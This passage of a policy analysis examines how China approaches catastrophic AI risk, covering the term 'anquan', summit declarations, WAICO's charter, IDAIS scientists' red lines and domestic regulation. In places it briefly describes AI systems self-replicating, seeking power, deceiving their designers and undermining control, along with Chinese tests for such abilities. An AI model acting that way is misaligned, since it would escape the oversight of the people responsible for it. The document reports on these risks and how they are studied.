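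In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argued that Western readers were projecting their own concerns onto "anquan". He quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". He also disagreed with Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who had found "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and international developers in a safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

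Colville's best evidence was the generative AI standard. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to it, so he took it as a guide to what they meant by *anquan*. The pledge mentions red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Colville looked at sample questions that a key body in the standard's drafting had helped to write. They included tests of whether a model would say that advocating human rights can threaten state power, or that Taiwan's democratisation undermines national unity. Western researchers might instead associate red-teaming with questions about pathogens.

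He then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and responded that the government was working hard to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

This is a strong argument against treating a shared word as proof of a shared concern, and Clark's sentence does look too generous. The standard's test bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks involving "socialist core values" and discrimination, but only 20 on each of the other 14. The list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological weapons or a system that escapes control, although a regulator could stretch "endangering national security" to cover biological weapons.

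The argument is weaker where it moves from the standard to the pledge. The standard mainly covers public services that can sway opinion, where one would expect rules about content. A company can use *anquan* for censorship in one document and for dangerous capabilities in another, much as an American company may use "safety" for both hate speech and bioweapons. The chatbots' answers about Uyghurs show that developers censor their models, but not whether they also test them for weapons knowledge. Colville himself acknowledged that Chinese companies have their own varying safety benchmarks, and that scientists on both sides were right to talk about catastrophic risks.

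He also pointed out, as optimists tend not to, that some of what Beijing does in the name of *anquan* would worsen a danger on some Western lists of AI catastrophes. The danger is that authoritarian governments will use AI to shape what their people believe.

### When a text names the hazard

Many recent Chinese texts explicitly mention the catastrophic hazards, so the best reply to Colville does not depend on how anyone translates *anquan*. Xi spoke of AI and "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) in July 2026, which Arcesati thinks was the first time he had done so specifically about AI. CAICT's expanded safety benchmark includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China reports that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, in a lecture published in March 2026, judged that the threat of CBRN misuse had risen from low to medium.

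Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have gone further and proposed a law that would require developers to monitor for, assess and prevent catastrophic crises caused by technical loss of control or cascading failures. On all three questions, this is hard to read as purely political, though it remains a proposal.

Some texts combine the different meanings. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the 2025 version of the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Sceptics and optimists could each support their view by accurately quoting only part of that list.

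Even "loss of control" is ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It lists two possible meanings, that a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, which would include a simple malfunction, or that people lose the ability to manage it. Arcesati suspects that the Party may be moving towards an even wider idea of human control, which would include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. She is not convinced that China's leaders share the fear, common among Western researchers, that an AI system might pursue its own goals.

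American and Chinese experts ran into this problem in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, and decided to write parallel glossaries so that each side would know what the other meant. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. It lists deception and self-replication among the possible causes, which are much more specific than a machine that breaks its rules.

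English speakers also use the two words inconsistently. Under CSET's distinction, stopping a terrorist from using a chatbot to make a pathogen counts as security, yet most people who work on the problem in English call it AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a few months later the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute continued to study loss of control, so a Chinese analyst who inferred from the new names that both governments had lost interest in safety would have been wrong at least about Britain.

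## What has Beijing signed and proposed abroad?

The ambiguity of *anquan* is less of a problem in international texts, because other governments have to accept the wording and much of it is negotiated in English. But almost none of the AI texts China has signed or proposed since 2023 are binding, so most are declarations with no penalty for breaking them, the weakest grade of evidence.

### Four summits and a rival initiative

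Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Beijing still stands by it, and reproduced it in its *Contribution by China* (2025) to a UN commission. The Initiative gives development and *anquan* equal weight and warns of risks that are hard to foresee. It calls for developers to keep AI under human control, for systems to be tested according to their risk, and for cooperation against misuse by terrorists. It also objects to exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. That complaint was clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its controls on chip exports the day before. The Initiative commits China to very little, because nearly all of it describes what "we" or "all countries" should do.

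Two weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which others had drafted. The declaration recognises a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It covers loss of control as well as misuse, mentioning "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China's signature is enough to refute the plain form of claim 1, that Chinese officials would refuse to acknowledge the risk or to join talks about it. The signatories promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and to write their own risk-based policies, which could differ according to national circumstances. China could do both without delaying any model. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on testing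 models before release. China was not part of that group, but the British hosts had reserved the session for like-minded countries, so its absence is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 gives less support to an optimistic view of China's position. China had no part in the leaders' session, which produced a declaration by ten countries and the EU. It attended the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign the resulting statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed. That statement was more specific than the Bletchley declaration. The ministers agreed to work out the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, and their examples included helping someone to acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed a separate set of commitments for developers. Beijing's reasons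 for not signing the ministers' statement are unclear. It may have wanted to avoid specific limits, or it may have resented being left out of the leaders' session.

In February 2025, China signed the Paris summit statement on AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and the British government complained that it did not deal properly with national security, so China's signature does not show that Beijing had become the most safety-minded of the three. Signing required China to give up even less than signing at Bletchley had.

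The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 ended with a declaration that both Washington and Beijing endorsed and that relied on voluntary measures. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites the Paris and New Delhi summits as evidence that Western countries have gradually played down AI safety in their diplomacy. New Delhi is weak evidence for that claim, because India hosted the summit. But severe risk had certainly become less prominent at the summits by then, and China neither hosted nor led the meetings where this happened.

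Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that Beijing praises inclusive governance but avoids commitments made outside its preferred forums. In September 2024, China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and it refused to endorse a blueprint for military AI at a summit in Seoul. Neither China nor the United States joined another declaration on military AI in early 2026. The pattern is real, but refusing to sign a human rights treaty is poor evidence of how a government views runaway AI or engineered pathogens.

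### What China proposed instead

China has had more success at the United Nations. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries with training, computing power, data and technical advice. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The resolution encourages but does not require states to help one another, and it has little to do with catastrophic risk. China followed it with an action plan on the same subject that September.

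The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, contains much more on safety. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) picked out the safety provisions among the plan's 13 proposals. Countries would share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. They would build shared platforms for safety tests and recognise one another's results. They would also spend more on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and develop ways to trace misuse. Open-source communities would get technical safety guidelines.

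Several of these measures would help against severe risks. With a working system for sharing threats, for example, a laboratory that discovered its model could plan a cyberattack on a power grid would have somewhere to report it. But Concordia AI's list includes no deadline and no level of danger at which a developer would have to stop. The plan also appeared under the conference's name rather than directly under the central government's, and Concordia AI could find no public body responsible for carrying it out.

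### WAICO and its charter

At the same conference Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed an international AI organisation. Officials said its goals were to deepen cooperation on innovation, spread the technology more evenly and coordinate governance. On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement founding it as the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in the city. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. No major Western democracy joined. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony, though WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

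As an institution, WAICO is stronger evidence than the declarations. What it is evidence of depends on the charter, which Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has gone through article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all;
- to expand cooperation and create an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development;
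- to bridge the gap in access to AI;
- to address AI's risks collectively and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

Only the last is about risk, and it does not single out severe risks. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members build capacity, and align their strategies, rules and technical standards. It will also encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem, promote global governance in step with the UN, and work with other international bodies. Its functions do not include testing models, investigating accidents or inspecting laboratories. The work on rules and standards could later cover severe risks if the members wanted it to, and Magliveras speculates that WAICO could eventually produce binding principles.

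Members decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, so the other members could formally outvote China. They are unlikely to use that power to impose safety limits on Chinese laboratories, because most of them joined for access to AI and a member that dislikes a decision can withdraw with a year's notice.

China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it in November 2026. The charter needs only three ratifications to take effect. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. In summarizing WAICO's priorities for reporters, a foreign ministry spokesman said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), but did not mention risk.

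### Xi's speech in Shanghai

The day after the signing, Xi opened WAIC in person for the first time in the conference's nine-year history. The first of his speech's four themes was openness. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, he called on countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

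Many listeners took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute disagreed in the institute's *AI Under Heaven*. Xi's slogan, *kaiyuan kaifang* (开源开放, "open source and openness"), dates from the 2017 AI plan and covers almost any sharing of research or technology. State media had used it that March for chip designs. Colville concluded that Beijing could withhold its most advanced models without contradicting the speech. The draft export controls of October 2026 suggest his caution was justified.

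Xi's second theme was risk. He called for constant human control of AI, and for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, roughly those that arise within AI systems and those that follow from their use. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that the prominence of this passage was new. Chinese leaders had usually left safety to the end of a speech or mentioned it only briefly. In Lu's view, Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested in it as they approached the frontier.

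According to China's State Council (2026), Xi urged countries in the same part of the speech to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Chinese officials usually use this phrase to mean American export controls on chips. The 2023 Initiative had also combined this complaint with concern about keeping AI under control.

People who attended the conference had different impressions of how far the concern extends. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and said a leading safety researcher had joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". Alvin Graylin, in the same collection, heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. He expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress with regulators,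 and thought joint work against the misuse of AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. Both accounts can be true, because a new phrase from Xi may take years to change what regulators do.

Three government bodies each published its own international plan around the time of the conference. The NDRC's plan covered building AI capacity abroad, and the industry ministry's covered ethics. The CAC's plan, on trustworthy AI agents, came closest to addressing the problem of control because it called for security governance over an agent's whole life cycle.

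### APEC and the Paris Call

China chaired the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in 2026, which gave it a chance to draft a text with the United States taking part. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that APEC already had an AI initiative from its 2025 summit in South Korea, which was mainly about development and mentioned security and reliability only in passing. In July 2026, ministers meeting in Chengdu adopted a further statement that set out a framework for cooperation on AI development.

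On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials, announced that members had reached an important consensus on AI and said they were focusing on safe deployment and responsible use. He gave no details of what they had agreed, according to Stan (2026), in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*. Two days later the leaders adopted a general outlook and a separate text on technology, the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (People's Daily, 2026). Its title suggests that the 21 members, whose interests differ widely, could agree on promoting jobs and growth. APEC's texts do not bind its members, and Chen's announcement is little evidence that they share a position on catastrophic risk, since he did not say what the consensus contained.

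Earlier that month, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. China did not sign, and neither did the United States, Google or Meta. China's absence is weak evidence of indifference, since so few governments signed. It is still notable because Beijing's own Action Plan had proposed shared testing and exchanging information about threats. This fits Wang's observation that Beijing prefers such measures in its own forums.

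### Shared rules or influence?

One reading of this record is that China wants influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described WAICO to DigiChina as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of getting developing countries to build on Chinese technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) made a similar case and added that a Chinese official had spoken privately of plans to vastly expand the membership, mostly with more countries from the Global South. China would be by far the strongest AI power in such an organisation, so it could easily set the agenda.

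WAICO's position outside the UN also weakens Beijing's claims about its approach to AI governance. The 2025 Action Plan supported a UN-centred approach. The same month, according to Yao, leaders of the BRICS countries, including China, rejected fragmented and duplicated governance of AI. A year later China founded WAICO as a separate organisation. However, Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, had said that WAICO could complement the UN's work, and its charter calls for convergence with that work.

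The other reading is that Beijing sincerely wants shared rules. It signed the strongest wording on catastrophe at Bletchley, in a text it did not control. It has also backed the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where it is one member among many. At a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2025, Ma called for major powers to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons and to cooperate against terrorist misuse. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, told the same meeting the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies, Concordia AI reported. Other governments share China's emphasis on access. In the more than 1,500 submissions to the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, governments put capacity-building first, while non-governmental groups mostly put safety first.

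Both motives are probably at work. Graylin judged the competitive reading right about Beijing's intent and the complementary one right about WAICO's substance, since the training and computing power WAICO promises are close to what the UN wants to fund. That seems fair, but it largely leaves out severe risk. China would have offered much the same training places if it wanted only influence, and if it were deeply worried about runaway AI, it would probably have asked WAICO to do something about it. The idea has some support in China. Several people told Graylin, without his raising it, that they would favour an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. China has not put anything like that into WAICO's charter.

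Chinese contacts argued to Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it cut corners on testing. The argument has some merit, since tests use chips that a company could use for training. But Chinese laboratories would surely use most of any extra chips to build stronger models, and Washington would be giving up chip controls, its main restriction, with no limit on Chinese models offered in return.

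## What do Chinese scientists say, and who listens?

Some of China's best-known AI scientists have asked for far stricter limits on AI than any their government has proposed abroad. They first attracted wide notice in May 2023 by signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chinese academics and industry leaders were among the signatories, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). One was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. The statement made no demands, so signing it committed nobody to much, but the signatures are direct evidence against claim 2, that China's leading scientists would not share the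 concern.

### Five joint statements

Later that year Chinese and Western scientists began writing joint statements at Track II meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The four founders were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who both teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu.

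The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Russell's research centre, CHAI, published the resulting statement as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to make developers accept independent audits. If a system crossed an agreed red line, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. That would be very hard with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

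The two versions of the Ditchley text suggest that its Chinese signatories did not soften their warning for Chinese readers. The English version says AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version replaces "may" with *jiang* (将), which reads more like "will".

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, drew more Chinese participants, including Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council. They agreed on five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

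- **Replication and improvement:** no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
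- **Deception:** no system should consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" would need precise definitions before anyone could test a model against them. The enforcement proposal was much more specific. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and a country whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Such a rule could seriously hurt Chinese companies that sell abroad. Yet IDAIS lists Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, among the signatories.

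The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which IDAIS drew up in Venice that September, proposed only limited testing for a model until its abilities reached an early-warning threshold, a sign that it might be close to a red line. Beyond that point, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design was safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Governments would also agree on how to report incidents and respond to emergencies.

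The Venice signatories, who again included Yao, Xue and Zeng, also wanted more money for research on verification. They hoped that audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips would eventually let one state check another's claims about safety. Their proposal partly answered Jason Matheny's 2023 objection that nobody could verify an international pause, though they conceded that the methods did not yet exist.

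By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists no longer placed the danger mostly in the future. They wrote that some systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Yao, Zhang, Xue and two people from the government academy CAICT signed the statement. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the meeting, but IDAIS lists two of his researchers, not him, as signatories.

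The most recent statement, which Yao, Zhang and others signed in London in April 2026, dealt mainly with misuse. They predicted that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, and they expected biological misuse to follow. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), proposes that models above a certain level of cyber capability be tested before release, and that a legal compact, rather than "voluntary commitments alone", set the rules. It also proposes that developers of open-weight models filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of their training data, and that governments require DNA manufacturers to screen customers' orders.

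The London text presents loss of control mainly as a later danger, for which current problems should serve as a warning. The signatories may have thought misuse was more urgent, or easier for governments to agree on. The text's proposals for open-weight models would place a heavy burden on Chinese companies, which release many of the best ones.

The same people have said similar things in China. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". On a panel described by Tsinghua AIIG, the institute that Xue directs, he and Zeng agreed with two Western experts that uncontrollable AI was plausible and that governments were doing too little about it.

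Few other unofficial channels deal with this subject. Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024, only two of which focused on frontier safety. Outside the formal dialogues, a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 and briefed its technical staff (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*).

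### What Chinese researchers work on

Papers are a useful check on signed statements because a research programme takes years, while signing takes little time. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024, compared with six a month over the previous seven months. Its count for April 2026 was 57, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The April figure is almost four times the monthly rate of early 2024, although a single month may be unusual and a count doesn't measure quality.

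Concordia AI counts only safety papers that deal with large models or AI for scientific research and to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. In 2024 it identified 11 key groups, each led by someone who had guided at least three such papers in about a year. Most were at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan. The exceptions included Shanghai AI Laboratory, ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. The last belongs to an American company, so Chinese and Western safety research are not entirely separate.

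Alignment was the most popular subject in 2024. Several groups studied "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a model after training. Others wrote tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on dangers such as biological and chemical harm and cyberattacks. A set from Tianjin University checks whether models seek power, and a test by a team from Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China covers the misuse of AI in chemistry. Researchers published little on how frontier models work internally.

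More recent papers deal with topics closer to the red lines. In late 2025 Concordia AI highlighted work on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves and on making protein-design models safe. Its 2026 newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* added interpretability and the security of agents. The count also includes subjects such as watermarking and deepfake detection, which have little to do with mass casualties. Some alignment research also has an obvious commercial use, because a model that follows instructions is a better product.

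Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went further in July 2025, testing 18 leading models for signs of dangerous abilities, including self-replication and strategic deception. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers called this a significant step but judged Chinese work of this kind "far more nascent" than its American and British equivalents. The research and the signatures both contradict claim 2, even though the field started small and remains behind.

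### CnAISDA

The scientists' most visible achievement at home is CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues trace it to a conference in Beijing in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute. A month later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set out its economic and social programme, called for "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete for the role of national institute, and nothing official happened for months.

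CnAISDA finally appeared at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. It was a coalition, so the government did not have to choose between competing institutions. Tsinghua provides its address and telephone number, and the other members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CCID. CCID, a body under the industry ministry that supports industrial development, has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development interests. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou are among the leaders, and the main public spokesperson is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has signed three of the IDAIS statements.

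CnAISDA represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Some of its members test models, but CnAISDA itself does not, and it showed few signs of taking on such work in China. Britain set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA started without a budget or staff, and its website was only in English, which suggests it was not designed to supervise Chinese companies.

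Its founding document calls for more than the organization has the power to do. It calls for scientific consensus on red lines and, in the English version, for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is weaker on this point because it asks for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds, the points at which somebody is supposed to act.

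The government's role in CnAISDA was unclear at first. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the NDRC, said publicly that several institutions had founded it with government support. Concordia AI noted that no official had confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in global discussions, and that its real effect will come from the extra standing it gives its members. It counts as an institution on the ladder of evidence, but one that took little commitment to create.

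### Routes to the leadership

Several of these scientists hold posts from which they can advise policymakers. Xue chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including the principle that AI must always remain under human control. This was two years before the Western alarm of 2023, so he can hardly have got the idea from IDAIS. Zhou has chaired a new working group on AI safety at TC260, the standards committee, since 2026. At its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. His vice-chairs come from CAICT and from bodies concerned with cybersecurity and policing, and the priorities that TC260 published a few days later ranged from agent safety to the protection of personal data. Zhou can influence what becomes a standard, but he shares that influence with people who have other concerns.

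Scientists reach China's top leaders through the Politburo's study sessions, where experts lecture the Party's 24 most senior officials. The April 2025 session was the first on AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The official summary included a warning of unprecedented risks and a call for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Three months later, at the World AI Conference, Zheng said that once AI was in charge of its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not previously spoken in public about such risks, and only one slide of his conference talk dealt with safety. It is not publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

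The Politburo's wording resembles the Venice statement of seven months earlier, which covered incident reports and contingency plans. Singer and colleagues think the group behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leadership. But the Third Plenum had already listed AI with pandemics and cybersecurity as a matter of public safety, and officials could have borrowed the language of monitoring and emergency response from those fields rather than from Yao's writing.

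Scientists' influence is easier to trace among lower-ranking officials. In 2024 Zhou proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability, like a line rising at that angle on a graph. A year later Huo, an official, praised it by name as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. However, following the law would not require anyone to stop building AI.

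### A small circle?

A sceptic can fairly point out that the same names keep coming up. IDAIS's lists for the first four statements contain only about 25 people from Chinese institutions, many of them used to dealing with foreigners. Fu was a diplomat, and Xue is dean of a master's programme with about 80 per cent of its students from abroad. They also have other reasons to promote the subject. In 2025 Yao said that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance, according to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. The lists include people from Zhipu AI, ByteDance and the start-up Stepfun, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

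Still, the number of signatories from Chinese institutions grew from four at Ditchley to 15 in Shanghai, and the research groups extend well beyond the signatories. Interest among readers is wider still. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* followed the reception of four Western essays on AI risk and found that discussions of one, "AI 2027", had drawn nearly 200,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Those views don't necessarily indicate agreement, and state-affiliated outlets and think tanks paid the essays little attention. Claim 2 was about leading scientists, so who signed matters more than how many did, and Yao is as eminent as any scientist in the country.

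The bigger problem is that foreigners hear much less from Chinese scientists who doubt extreme risks than from those who worry about them. Organisers of dialogues on these risks naturally invite people who are worried, and a scientist who finds the worry silly has no reason to sign anything or fly to Venice. Only surveys can show how common the doubters are, but a report from a major state-affiliated think tank suggests that they have influence at home. The think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to a summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The signatories also disagree on some points. When CnAISDA was launched, Fu publicly disputed Bengio's warnings about powerful open-source models, arguing that openness makes faults easier to find.

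Access to senior officials is also limited evidence of influence. After the Beijing dialogue, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account published by FAR.AI, whose chief executive signed the statement. Such enthusiasm does not commit them to any action. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and best-known scientist to warn about AI, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, with Yao also present. The official summary referred to balancing development with safety, as Chinese officials do on most occasions when they discuss AI.

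A better test is whether Beijing adopts any of the scientists' requests that would slow Chinese companies down. Some recent Chinese standards reflect their warnings, but by October 2025 AI Frontiers had found little substantive action by CnAISDA or the wider Chinese system against dangers on a global scale. At Ditchley, Yao, Zhang and Zeng asked governments to "rein in reckless competition". But three years later, Lee recounts, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" in response to Dario Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown.

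## What do China's own rules say about catastrophic risk?

The scientists' requests would slow a Chinese company down only if a regulator could punish it for ignoring them, and much of what the Chinese authorities publish on AI is not enforceable. Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts this material into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Companies must obey laws passed by the National People's Congress, rules issued by the CAC and the ministries, and mandatory national standards. A recommended standard is only advice unless a regulator uses it as a test. Frameworks, practice guides and research reports are not binding. Nearly everything Beijing has written about catastrophic risk is in recommended standards or these non-binding documents.

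### What the 2023 measures require

The main binding text on chatbots and image generators is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China.

A company preparing to launch a chatbot must first make sure its training data comes from lawful sources and respects copyright and personal information. It then tests the model using the method in the recommended national standard that lists 31 risks. The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It also checks that the model refuses the questions it should refuse and answers harmless ones, so a chatbot that avoids every mention of Chinese politics would also fail.

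If the service could sway public opinion, the company files its assessment with the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there test the model themselves and send the file to the national office. After launch, a company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also warn or cut off customers who use the service to break the law.

The measures ban content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or endangers national security, along with pornography and harmful falsehoods. Even if a regulator stretched the clauses on terrorism and national security to cover nerve agents, the measures would not require a company to find out whether its model can explain how to make one, or whether it would resist a shutdown. Concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs have also shaped China's binding AI rules,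 but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that they were secondary to control of political content.

The exemption for in-house models leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control. That danger can begin inside a laboratory, when a company gives a powerful agent access to its own computers, and the company doesn't have to file anything at that stage.

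Binding rules since then have mostly dealt with other social harms. A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. In April 2026 the CAC published measures on AI companions. They ban AI partners for minors and took effect three months later. The CAC can clearly produce binding rules quickly when it wants them, and so far it has done so for deepfakes and emotional dependence. AI Safety in China reported that the country's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, also dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

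### Oversight without duties

The Third Plenum's call in July 2024 for a system of AI safety supervision was an instruction from the Party to officials, not a rule for companies. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, put the idea into legislation. Under its new article on AI, the state will support research and development and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI read the article mainly as a policy signal. The article creates no new obligations for developers and does not directly address the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, a notable omission in a cybersecurity law.

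In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines on AI emergencies that set out how organisations can classify, grade and respond to security incidents. The guidelines provide some of what the Politburo had asked for that April, but they do not explicitly address frontier risks. For example, a company whose AI agent had copied itself to outside servers would have to decide on its own how to grade the incident.

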